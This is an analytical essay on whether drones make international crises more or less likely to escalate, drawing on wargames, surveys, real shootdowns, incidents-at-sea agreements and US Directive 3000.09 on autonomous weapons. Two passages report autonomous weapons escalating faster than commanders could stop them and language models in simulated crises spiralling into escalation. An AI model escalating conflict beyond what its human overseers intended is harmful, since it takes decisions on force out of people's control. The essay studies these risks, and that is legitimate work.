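An insured driver may take more risks because somebody else pays for the accident. Economists call this moral hazard. Lin-Greenberg (2025) applies the idea to governments in *The Remote Revolution*, a book about drones in international crises, arguing that they send drones more often and to riskier places because they lose little when a drone is destroyed. Schleusener, in *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, quotes the book's forecast of "more but milder conflicts".

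The publisher's description of the book says its findings "prove conclusively" that drones destabilise crises far less than people commonly argue. The author is more cautious, calling the book's predictions "probabilistic rather than deterministic" (quoted in Dizikes, 2025, *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*).

In a two-day wargame that CNAS ran in October 2015, players behaved much as the moral hazard argument predicts. Four teams representing fictitious states and armed groups played 12 scenarios against one another. According to CNAS's *Game of Drones*, the states used drones for missions they might have considered too dangerous for pilots, such as flying over a rival's territory. This reduced the risk of each operation but made the teams more likely to enter a conflict. The teams also shot down one another's drones without hesitation and suffered little backlash. Every team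 had drones in every scenario, however, so the game does not show what the same players would have done without them.

CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, a survey experiment from the following year, measured these effects using 259 Americans' answers to three questions about a territorial dispute. About 52% approved of sending drones into the disputed area with an even chance of losing them, compared with about 42% for crewed aircraft. If the rival sent an aircraft into the area, 72% would shoot it down if it was a drone and 45% if it had a crew. If the rival shot down an American drone, 23% would respond by shooting down the rival's next plane, compared with 64% if the rival shot down a crewed aircraft.

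When an aircraft has no crew, its owner is more willing to send it and the defender is more willing to shoot it down. In the dissertation, 51% of officers would have shot down an armed drone approaching a base, compared with 10% for a crewed attack jet doing the same. In a related wargame, teams that faced the jet wondered whether its pilot was lost, had a broken radio or wanted to defect. Teams that faced a drone were quicker to assume it was hostile, although drones can also stray.

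The moral hazard has some limits. The drone has to be able to do the job, and Lin-Greenberg found that the public would rather risk troops on a mission likely to succeed than send a drone on one likely to fail. Drones may also prevent some conflicts by giving governments better information about what a rival is doing.

The restraint may also have limits. CNAS surveyed 263 people in India who, like the Americans, were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. But the type of aircraft made no statistically significant difference to whether they would shoot one down or escalate after losing one. CNAS suggests that long experience of clashes over Kashmir may explain this. If Indian leaders think the same way, drones would lead to more incidents without making the responses more restrained. Foreign experts in another part of the survey answered much as American experts did, so the Indian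 result may not be typical, but it is a good reason not to assume that people in every country would be as restrained as the Americans.

### Adding up the risk

The American answers allow a crude estimate of whether moral hazard outweighs restraint. Respondents were 1.6 times as likely to shoot down a drone as a crewed aircraft, but about 0.36 times as likely to escalate after losing a drone as after losing a crewed aircraft. Multiplying these ratios gives each drone flight about 58% of the escalation risk of a crewed flight, so governments could fly drones about 1.7 times as often before the total risk matched that of crewed flights. Approval of sending drones was only about 1.2 times as high as approval of sending crewed aircraft, which suggests that restraint outweighs moral hazard.

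But approval of a single flight does not show how often governments would fly. The US Air Force has flown its Predators and Reapers about six times as much as its crewed surveillance aircraft, though mostly where few people could shoot at them. If governments used drones that freely in disputed airspace, the restraint would not be enough to offset the extra flights.

An invented example shows how the sum can go either way. Imagine a year of tension over a disputed border:

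| | Crewed aircraft | Drones, used sparingly | Drones, used freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 20 | 40 | 200 |
| Share that the rival shoots down | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Shootdowns | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Chance that a shootdown brings armed retaliation | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| **Expected retaliations** | **0.6** | **0.4** | **2.0** |
| Chance that a retaliation leads to war | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| **Expected wars** | **0.06** | **0.01** | **0.05** |

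In this example, each crewed flight has a 3% chance of provoking retaliation and each drone flight a 1% chance. Drones therefore provoke fewer retaliations until they fly three times as often, which here means 60 drone flights against 20 crewed ones. At 200 flights, drones provoke more than three times as many retaliations as the crewed aircraft but slightly fewer wars, because each retaliation is milder. Whether this "more but milder" pattern is an improvement depends on how much one minds the small clashes.

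The table also uses the same chance of retaliation for the twentieth loss as for the first, which is probably too optimistic. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks could bring stronger responses, particularly from a state with few drones. If the chance of retaliation rose to 30% for the last ten shootdowns, the expected number of retaliations would double to four and the expected number of wars would reach 0.10, well above the figure for crewed aircraft.

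### When software returns fire

The Predator in the 2017 games was unarmed, flown by a pilot on the ground, and hit by a missile without provocation. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published by RAND in 2020, describes a wargame about autonomous machines, set in a future Asia where China is the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it. All four countries have AI and autonomous weapons.

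The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. In another invented example, each side's software answers an attack within ten seconds, and a commander needs five minutes to find out what is going on and stop it. The two sides could make 30 attacks in that time. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to calm things down.

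The drone team that first decided to bomb the missile site had half an hour to reconsider, and changed its mind. Software permitted to return fire would have launched the attack before anyone could reconsider. So although removing the crew seems to favour restraint, making the aircraft autonomous may leave no time for it.

Yuna Wong, the lead author, describes another turning point in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. Instead the fighting grew until it killed people, and Wong recalls that "it was a different game after that". This fits the surveys, in which a death increased support for bombing the most. Remote-controlled restraint applies when a state loses a drone, but a drone that kills somebody gives the victim's government the same reason for anger as a crewed aircraft would.

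RAND also found in its wargame that crewed systems may deter attacks better than uncrewed ones because they show a stronger commitment. An attacker has to expect the United States to respond if an attack on an ally would also kill Americans, and has less reason to expect this when the aircraft are uncrewed. Players in the CNAS game noticed the same thing and sometimes chose not to use their drones because doing so signalled hesitancy. One team preferred a crewed patrol aircraft in a dispute at sea because a rival that interfered with it would more clearly look like the aggressor.

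This weakness follows directly from remote-controlled restraint. An enemy who knows that Washington will not bomb anyone for shooting down a Predator has less reason not to shoot down the next one. However, RAND also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. Perhaps allies can feel just as well protected while an enemy feels freer to shoot, but one exploratory game is not enough to tell.

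Players also showed resolve by changing how much autonomy their weapons had. A government that lets its software fire without human approval signals to its rival that it may be unable to stop a fight once one begins. That might well deter an attack, but it also makes accidental escalation, which occurred in the same game, more likely.

RAND did not run a comparison game with slower or crewed weapons, so its game shows that machine speed can cause escalation in a plausible scenario, but not how often or by how much. The fear of such escalation is common enough to have a name, "flash wars", as CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* notes. A September 2026 article in War on the Rocks calls for wargames designed like scientific experiments, with controlled variables and enough repetitions for statistics, to "move beyond anecdote".

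Much of the newer work studies AI used for planning rather than for flying aircraft. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) ran a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 107 national security experts and, separately, with language models in their place. In the small experiments behind *AI as Strategist*, even models that were aware of the risk of escalation could fall into a spiral of moves and countermoves. The paper describes this evidence as anecdotal. It supports the worry about speed but doesn't show how anyone would react to the loss of a drone.

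*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans. The experiments varied how autonomous a system was and measured support for using force, trust in the system, and how much people blamed a drone's operators for a mistake that killed civilians. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a 2026 experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support in similar ways in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

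These experiments measure what people think of autonomous weapons and the soldiers responsible for them, but retaliation depends on what the other side thinks. Suppose a drone wingman shoots down a foreign pilot by mistake, and the US government explains that the software misread the target. The pilot's government might take this as an accident and hold back. Or it might be angrier because the Americans had let a machine decide, and less reassured because a general's apology does not change how the other drones will behave.

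A researcher could easily test which reaction is more likely by rerunning the Dakastan scenario twice. In one version, the drone would be flying itself when the missile hit it. In the other, it would have fired on a Katunian patrol without an order before the missile hit it. Other teams could play Katunia and decide how to respond after the drone killed their soldiers.

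## Shootdowns and airspace incursions

The players in Lin-Greenberg's wargames knew that nobody had really died, but governments have made similar decisions about real incidents. Turkey shot down two aircraft near the Syrian border within six weeks in the autumn of 2015, and Russia had to decide how to respond each time.

### Turkey and Russia, 2015

On 16 October 2015, Turkish jets shot down a small drone that had crossed from Syria, and it crashed about 3 km inside Turkey. The Turkish military said the drone's operators had ignored three warnings but did not explain how it had sent them, according to the Associated Press report *Turkey shoots down drone at border with Syria* (2015). Russia took no visible action in response.

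On 24 November Turkish F-16s shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber with two men aboard. Both ejected, but gunfire from the ground killed the pilot as he parachuted down. A Russian marine died in the rescue attempt (Institute for the Study of War, *Russia Security Update*, 2015).

This time Russia responded by sending long-range air defence missiles to its base in Syria and giving its bombers fighter escorts. It also moved the cruiser Moskva to the coast, "ready to destroy any aerial target" that threatened Russian aircraft, according to AINonline's *Turkey Takes Action Against Russia's Syrian Air War* (2015). Russia stopped charter flights to Turkey and ended visa-free travel, Seton Hall University reports. Lin-Greenberg adds that Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. It did not attack Turkey itself.

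The two incidents, which Inkstick's *Ladder Theory* calls "a grim A-B test", differed in more than whether a crew was aboard. Russia never admitted that the drone was its own. An American official said it was, according to The Durango Herald's *Turkey shoots down drone*, and the wreck looked like an Orlan-10, a Russian reconnaissance drone. Moscow replied that all its drones were operating "as planned", as The Quint's *Turkish Jet Shot Down Unidentified Drone Near Syria* reports. If the drone was Russian, the denial is evidence for remote-controlled restraint, because a government that has lost no crew can pretend that nothing happened. If the drone belonged to the Syrian army, Russia had lost nothing and had no reason to retaliate. The American statement and the wreck make it more likely that the drone was Russian.

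Relations had also worsened by November. From 20 November Russian aircraft were bombing villages of Syrian Turkmens, who have close ties to Turkey, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Russia and Turkey Two Friends Become Enemies*. Some of the air strikes after Russia lost the jet may therefore have continued an earlier campaign. The sanctions are better evidence of retaliation, since Russia imposed them only after the loss.

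### Iran and the United States, 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an uncrewed US Navy RQ-4, a version of the Global Hawk worth about $130 million. The United States said the drone had been over international waters, and Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace.

American forces prepared to strike Iranian radars and missile batteries. President Trump wrote the next day that he had stopped the attack ten minutes beforehand, when a general told him 150 people would die. He called this "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". Trump later said he had never given final approval, although a senior official said planes were already in the air, according to The Iran Primer.

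The drone's lack of a crew may not have been the only reason Trump called off the strikes. The War Zone's *Here's Everything We Know About The U.S. Strikes On Iran* (2019) calls it hard to believe that nobody had given him a casualty estimate earlier. It also mentions unconfirmed reports that he had learned some of Iran's own leaders were angry about the shootdown.

The United States did retaliate in other ways. Trump announced more sanctions, and within hours of the shootdown American cyber forces disabled a database that Iran's Revolutionary Guard used to target oil tankers, according to *U.S. Military Carried Out Secret Cyber Strike on Iran* (Nakishima and Sonne, 2019). Abdollah (2019), in *AP Sources*, describes an attack on computers that controlled missile launchers, and says the United States had planned it after earlier attacks on two tankers. It might therefore have gone ahead even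 if Iran had not shot down the drone. International Crisis Group notes that Iran's communications minister said no American cyberattack had succeeded.

This incident is the best real-world evidence for remote-controlled restraint, because Trump gave the missing crew as his reason for holding back. But he was comparing 150 expected Iranian deaths with no American ones, and he might have approved a strike that was expected to kill nobody. If the planes really were in the air when he called off the strike, the United States also came very close to retaliating.

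Six months later a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and the United States blamed a militia backed by Iran. Within about a week Trump had ordered air strikes on the militia and the killing of Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most prominent general. The contractor's death was not the only provocation, since a crowd had attacked the American embassy in Baghdad in the meantime. But Trump still responded far more violently to a rocket attack that killed an American than to the loss of a $130 million drone.

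The drone's lack of a crew may also have made Iran more willing to shoot. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, whose forces destroyed the drone, said they had spared an American P-8 patrol aircraft with 35 people aboard. A P-8 doesn't normally carry that many, but an American official confirmed that one was nearby. Hajizadeh had an interest in making Iran look humane. If the claim is true, it fits the surveys in which people were more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft.

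Four weeks later the United States said one of its warships had brought down an Iranian drone. Iran denied losing one, as Russia had in 2015.

### The Black Sea collision, 2023

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea. They dumped fuel on it and flew in front of it. One then hit its propeller, and the operators had to bring the drone down in international waters, according to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023). FLYING's *Russian Fighter Downs USAF MQ-9 Reaper Over Black Sea* reports that Russia denied any contact and blamed a sharp manoeuvre by the drone. Two days later, the Pentagon released video from the Reaper's camera that shows a jet releasing fuel as it approaches and, afterwards, a bent propeller blade.

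A collision with an uncrewed aircraft can still kill the crew of the other aircraft. When a Russian Su-27 collided with an American MQ-9 Reaper, the only people in danger were the Russian pilots. An American general said that the Su-27 had nearly crashed too, according to The Insider's *Russian Su-27 fighter jet collides with US MQ-9 Reaper drone*. If it had, Russia would have lost a pilot and could have blamed an American drone.

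The United States summoned the Russian ambassador and kept flying, though it reportedly moved its drones further from Crimea. The response was cautious, but it gave Russia part of what it presumably wanted. One of the wargame teams that lost a Predator also moved its flights further away.

The Americans would probably have been careful even if the Reaper had carried a crew, because they wanted to avoid a war with Russia over Ukraine. In September 2022 a Russian fighter released a missile near a British RC-135 surveillance aircraft carrying up to 30 people over the Black Sea. Britain accepted Russia's explanation that the missile had malfunctioned, paused the flights and then resumed them with fighter escorts. Nobody died, and it is not known what Britain would have done if the missile had hit.

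### An agreement written for pilots

The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on rules for such encounters half a century earlier. In the 1960s their ships and aircraft often harassed one another. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in May 1972. Russia later inherited the Soviet Union's obligations.

The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American crews, lists what the agreements forbid. Crews may not aim weapons at the other side's ships or aircraft in mock attacks, fire flares at them dangerously, dazzle a cockpit with searchlights or jam their communications. Aircraft should also keep a safe distance apart.

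But the agreement defines an aircraft as a "manned" military craft. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) argues that the Russian pilots would have violated the agreement if the Reaper had had a crew. Because the Reaper was uncrewed, they could do the same things without clearly breaking it.

A second agreement between the two countries, from 1989, uses a broader definition, "any military aircraft" (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990), which seems to include drones. But it covers only four dangers: straying into the other side's territory, hazardous use of lasers, hampering operations in designated caution areas, and interfering with command networks. Dumping fuel on a drone over open water does not clearly fit any of them.

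Twelve NATO countries signed incidents-at-sea agreements with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. Any of these agreements that uses the American definition has the same gap.

CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), also by Shugart, concedes that better-worded rules likely would not have prevented the Reaper collision, because a state can choose to break an agreement. The agreement might have been more useful afterwards, because it lets American naval officers raise an incident with the Russian naval attaché soon after it happens, without making a diplomatic protest, and go through the evidence at a later review. The US Navy tells its crews that video is by far the most convincing evidence. A Reaper films almost everything it does, so drone footage should be good evidence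 of harassment.

### Drones as the intruders

In those cases a state lost an aircraft and had to decide how to respond. In others, the drones were the provocation.

**Poland, September 2025.** During a Russian attack on Ukraine with more than 400 drones, about 20 entered Polish airspace. Many were Gerberas, cheap decoys that usually carry no explosives. The drones had no crews, but they endangered people on the ground and the NATO pilots sent to intercept them. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down up to four. Poland closed several airports and called for consultations with its allies, and NATO sent more aircraft to its eastern border. Neither attacked Russia in response. A missile from a Polish F-16 reportedly went astray and hit a house, which may have been the worst damage to any building in the incident.

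Nine days later, three crewed Russian MiG-31 fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, and NATO jets escorted them out without firing. The alliance had shot down drones but not crewed aircraft in the same month, which is consistent with the surveys. But the two incursions also posed different dangers. The MiGs were over the Gulf of Finland, close to an ordinary route between Russian cities, and their pilots could see the escorts and leave. The drones were flying towards Polish towns and could not respond to an escort.

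**India and Pakistan, May 2025.** After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan on 7 May. The two air forces fought that night, and Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian jets. Over the next three days both sides sent drones across the border. India used one-way drones against air defences, and said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones in a single night. On 10 May each side attacked the other's air bases, and they agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon.

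Here the drones endangered soldiers and civilians on both sides, and the fighting went beyond drones. India said it struck air defences around Lahore on 8 May in response to Pakistani drones and missiles, which suggests that the drones were part of the escalation. That fits the CNAS survey, in which Indians, unlike Americans, were not significantly more restrained about drones. The drones also made air defences reveal themselves, which would have helped either side prepare for the attacks on air bases. One could still argue that they bought time, since both governments could hit back for three days without risking more pilots.

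The nuclear weapons on both sides and American pressure probably influenced the ceasefire more than the kind of aircraft did. India said on 11 May that all its pilots were home, but didn't admit losing any aircraft until almost three weeks later. A government can hide the loss of a crewed jet too, as long as the crew survives and lands on its own side of the border.

**Iran and the United States, February 2026.** On 3 February an American F-35 shot down an Iranian drone flying towards the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln in the Arabian Sea. The carrier had thousands of people aboard. The American military said the drone's intent was "unclear". Iran did not retaliate, and the two countries held talks in Oman three days later.

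The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February, mainly because of the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. There is no good reason to think that the drone shootdown contributed, so a researcher who simply counted shootdowns followed by war would wrongly count this case as escalation.

The war is poor evidence on retaliation. The United States lost Reapers worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but it was already bombing the country that shot them down, so nobody can tell which strikes, if any, were a response to those losses. Remote-controlled restraint concerns crises short of war, before fighting makes drone losses routine.

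### Why the cases cannot settle the matter

The most serious problem is that governments choose where to send drones. If they send them on less important missions, they may respond mildly to losing one only because the mission did not matter much. Lin-Greenberg replies that China flies drones over disputed waters and that the United States has sent them to the Baltic states, close to Russia. These examples show that drones fly where the stakes are high, but not that the stakes are as high as on a typical crewed flight in the same area.

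The bias could also be in the opposite direction. If governments send drones instead of pilots to the most dangerous places, drones will be involved in more of the incidents that were likely to escalate anyway, which would make them look more provocative than they are.

The public record may also miss drone losses that draw no response, because they are less likely to make the news than those that lead to air strikes. It therefore probably exaggerates how often states retaliate for drones, although secret retaliation has the opposite effect. The public learned of the 2019 cyberattack because officials talked to reporters, and there may have been others that nobody leaked.

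States do not always retaliate when an aircrew is killed. In 1962 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, but President Kennedy did not retaliate. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane with 31 people aboard. The United States mobilised a large force but never attacked. Both presidents feared a much bigger war. If Turkey had shot down only the Su-24 and Russia had done nothing more than protest, there would have been precedents for that response.

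The real cases are therefore consistent with the experiments but add little independent support. They do show that leaders sometimes reason as the wargame players did, which wargames alone could not confirm.

### If the aircraft had decided for itself

There is no good evidence that software decided to cross a border or open fire in any of these incidents. A pilot on the ground was flying the Reaper, and drones like those that reached Poland normally fly to coordinates that a crew has entered. If the aircraft had acted autonomously, the other side would have found it harder to work out whose they were, what they were doing and whether anyone had ordered them to do it.

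According to CNAS, outsiders cannot readily verify who owns a drone, because manufacturers sell the same model to several countries. CNAS says they also cannot readily verify whether a drone is flying autonomously or under remote control. A state whose autonomous aircraft has attacked someone could therefore blame either human error or the software, and the victim would have trouble disproving either claim.

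A drone's owner may not be responsible for its route. Ukrainian drones have entered NATO airspace, and a government that looked only at the markings on the wreck would blame Ukraine. Just Security considers whether Russian electronic warfare diverted them there on purpose or as a side effect of defending Russia, and finds that intent is the critical legal issue.

Intent is harder still to judge when an aircraft has no crew. When a fighter intercepts a crewed aircraft, the pilots can talk by radio, rock their wings or look at each other, and a lost pilot will usually turn round. A drone that keeps flying may be hostile, may have lost its link or may have no radio that can receive the warning. The operator of a remotely piloted drone knows which is true and might telephone the other side, but the commander of an autonomous drone may not have expected what it did.

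The Forge, an Australian military journal, warns that opponents may take errors by such systems for deliberate acts. NDU Press (2023) distinguishes accidental escalation, which nobody intended to set off, from inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act has consequences that its author did not foresee. If an autonomous wingman fires at a foreign fighter because of a faulty sensor, that is an accident, and the wingman's owner can apologise for it. But if the sensor works and the wingman fires as designed because the fighter has come within a distance that the programmers defined as threatening, the owner has no malfunction to apologise for, even though no person wanted to shoot at that fighter.

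Soldiers have also acted without their government's approval, as Soviet officers did when they shot down the U-2 in 1962. Moscow could tell its officers not to do it again, but a government whose software has made a mistake has to assume that every aircraft running the same version might repeat it, and may need to ground them all in the middle of a crisis.

Shared software also makes the number of aircraft in an incursion weaker evidence of intent. After 20 drones crossed into Poland in one night in September 2025, Prime Minister Donald Tusk rejected President Trump's suggestion that the incursion could have been a mistake. The number supports Tusk's view if drones go astray independently, since 20 are unlikely to do so on the same night. But a jammer or a software fault can send 20 astray together, and when autonomous aircraft run identical code, a fault is likely to make many of them do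 the same wrong thing.

### Would anyone believe an apology?

Governments have believed explanations of this kind before. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile that flew about 124 km into Pakistan. India took two days to admit it, blamed a technical malfunction and later dismissed three officers. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation but did not retaliate.

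Britain's acceptance of the Russian explanation in 2022 is less reassuring, because the BBC reported a year later that the Russian pilot had fired on purpose after misunderstanding an order. Britain seems to have accepted the malfunction story partly because it was convenient. In both cases nobody had died and neither government wanted a fight. An apology would be much harder to accept after a wingman had killed a pilot, or during a crisis like that of May 2025.

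Words alone shouldn't change many minds, because a guilty government would say the same thing. Imagine that a victim sees a 30% chance that an attack was deliberate. An innocent attacker would always blame a malfunction, and a guilty one would do so nine times in ten. Hearing the excuse should lower the victim's suspicion only to 28%. Now imagine that the attacker grounds its fleet and hands over the flight logs, which six in ten innocent states would do but only one in ten guilty ones. The suspicion falls to about 7%. (The figures are invented.)

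Engineers can feed the recorded sensor data back into the aircraft's software and see whether it makes the same mistake, which they can't do with a pilot's memory. But the victim has to trust that the logs and the software are genuine. Letting foreign engineers examine them would reveal how to fool every other aircraft in the fleet, so even an innocent government might well refuse and look guilty as a result.

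### Rules for uncrewed forces

Most proposals for preventing such incidents would extend existing rules for crewed ships and aircraft. Shugart focuses on the United States and China, which signed agreements on safe encounters in 2014 and 2015. Those agreements cover acts such as shining lasers at people, but not blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. The table draws on suggestions by Shugart and CNAS, who also raised some of the difficulties it lists.

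| Proposed rule | Can the other side check it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Don't blind a drone's sensors or jam its control link | Often, if the drone records what happened | Jamming is a standard defence against drones |
| Give drones a radio frequency on which crewed aircraft can reach them | Yes, by calling | Somebody, or some software, has to answer |
| Signal when a drone has "gone rogue" | It can hear the signal but not tell if it is true | A state could use it to excuse a deliberate intrusion |
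| Fly only unarmed drones in certain areas during a crisis | Sometimes, by looking | A closed weapons bay hides what is inside |
| Put no nuclear weapons on drones | Not readily | Each side must take the other's word |

The rogue signal is the most interesting of these because it deals directly with intent. It would work best if sending it had a drawback for the owner, such as accepting that anyone could shoot the drone down. A state would then be less tempted to use the signal as an excuse, and the other side could fire without starting a dispute. The signal would not help if the drone's radio had failed or if its software had made an error it did not detect.

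CNAS recommends that the United States declare that its drones will also follow the existing rules, then negotiate small changes with China and leave the harder ones until later. Breaking Defense reports that participants in a wargame run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a Californian think tank, concluded that this would be worthwhile even if China refused to join or cheated. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* instead proposes a new Autonomous Incidents Agreement. Drone boats raise the same problem at sea. *Caught in the Undertow* (Baker, 2025) argues that their poor fit with maritime law may make escalation less predictable.

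Sceptics can point to a mixed record. The 1972 agreement reduced collisions, but Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s. India and China had agreed to limit weapons on their border, but in 2020 their soldiers killed one another there with clubs and fists. Shugart thinks, probably rightly, that more would have died without the agreement. Broken rules can also make a crisis worse by giving the wronged side a justification for retaliating. China might also see an American declaration as an attempt to write the rules in America's favour.

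A more awkward objection is that the gap may be useful. Shugart suggests that drones can serve as a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, since states can harass or even destroy them to make a point without killing anyone. If an agreement gave drones the same protection as crewed aircraft, a government might feel obliged to respond when one was shot down. Negotiators could avoid much of this risk by regulating how aircraft approach one another and leaving open how a state should respond to a loss. The Russian pilots over the Black Sea would then have broken the rules by flying dangerously, even if the Reaper had survived.

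CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* says states are unlikely to settle such norms soon unless the United States takes more of a lead. States' restraint over drone losses may be part of the reason. The superpowers negotiated in 1972 because their crews were in danger, whereas a government that can tolerate losing a drone has less reason to negotiate over how others treat it.

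## The Pentagon's rule on human judgment over force

Governments have agreed on few rules for encounters between drones, but the US military has a detailed rule, known as Directive 3000.09, on how much its own weapons may do without a person. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023 (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023). It is an internal order, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

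Whether a weapon needs special approval under the directive depends mainly on whether a person or the weapon selects the target, not on its price or whether it has a crew. A $350 drone that picks its own targets needs the same approval as a $28 million wingman that does so. The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft, cyber weapons, mines, or munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example by wire. It therefore does not apply to the unarmed MQ-25 tanker, and probably not to a fibre-optic drone that its operator steers into the target.

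### No requirement for a human in the loop

The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, though many people read it that way, and the phrase "in the loop" appears nowhere in it.

The Congressional Research Service describes human judgment as a person's involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. If a commander knows that a stretch of sea contains only enemy warships and launches a missile that chooses among them, the commander has exercised judgment even though nobody picked the ship it hits.

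Pentagon officials sometimes encourage the misunderstanding that the directive requires a person in the loop. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that in June 2026 one official cited the directive as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, though it may be true of what American forces have done so far. Much of the directive sets out how to approve weapons that attack without a person in the loop, which would be pointless if it banned them. Michael Horowitz, the official who worked on the 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported.

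The US government has deliberately left "appropriate" undefined. In a 2018 paper it argued that the right level of judgment varies between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon. That is reasonable, since there is no time to deliberate over firing a gun that must stop a missile within seconds, as there is when planning an air raid. But without a definition, it is hard to show that anyone has broken the rule.

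Other requirements are more definite. The armed services must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Operators need controls they can understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and a clear way to switch its functions on and off. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off or get more input from an operator, though a drone that has lost its radio link can only break off.

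### The senior review

Those requirements also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, but many autonomous weapons need a senior review as well. Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, which usually begins after engineers complete a preliminary design. They are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces. Before the weapon enters operational use, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

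At the first review, officials check that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and comes with a plan for testing. At the second, they look at test results, training, and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. The weapon also needs a legal review each time. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, so a service can try out an autonomous weapon before the second approval.

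The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, if nobody intends them to have an autonomous mode as well;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect staffed bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, from very fast or very large attacks;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect drones or uncrewed vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

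"Supervised" means an operator can step in and stop an attack. Supervised weapons are exempt only if they select "materiel", or equipment, as targets.

The exemption is looser for protecting drones than for protecting people. A weapon that defends a crewed ship is exempt only if it is there to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks", but that condition is missing for a weapon that defends a drone. On a literal reading, the Air Force could let its wingmen fire automatically at whatever threatens them, with an operator watching, and never hold a senior review. (Its promise that only a person will release their weapons is stricter.)

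Much would then depend on what counts as materiel. An incoming missile plainly does, but a fighter has a pilot inside. If officials counted the fighter as materiel, a wingman could autonomously kill a foreign pilot even though the three officials had never approved the wingman for that purpose.

The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the requirements for human judgment and testing still apply. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, by which time the weapon may have been in combat for a month. The Pentagon must also give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last.

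### Classifying four weapons

The definitions are easier to judge when applied to the kinds of weapon that armed forces are now buying.

| Weapon | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone wingman whose shots a person approves | Semi-autonomous | No, unless it also has an autonomous mode |
| Drone that completes an attack on a chosen target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Loitering weapon that finds its own target | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding |
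| Automated base defence | Supervised autonomous | No, if it protects a staffed base from fast or mass attacks by drones or missiles |

An uncrewed wingman counts as semi-autonomous if an operator orders it to attack one track or a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. An order to attack any enemy fighter in an area does not meet this definition, because the directive's glossary excludes a general class or type of target. A wingman built to accept such orders would need the senior review.

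The difficulty is that a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if its owners *intend* it to attack only what an operator has selected, even if it is capable of more. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can find and track targets and coordinate attacks by themselves. The company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still decide whether to attack. The directive forbids commanders to use such a drone autonomously without approval, but the only technical barrier may be a software setting.

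Ukrainian drones that guide themselves on the final approach to a target chosen by an operator are clearly semi-autonomous under the directive, which lists terminal guidance among the functions that such weapons may have. The directive sets no maximum time or distance between the operator's choice and the strike. If the software switches to the wrong object on the way, the strike would count as an "unintended engagement", a failure to be tested for, and the drone would remain semi-autonomous. A drone can therefore avoid senior review even if its tracker is prone to switching to objects that nobody chose.

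Russia's V2U loitering weapon, if it works as the wreckage suggests, would need both approvals in the United States. It would still need them if it had a radio link that let an operator stop it, because the exemption for supervised weapons covers only those used for defence.

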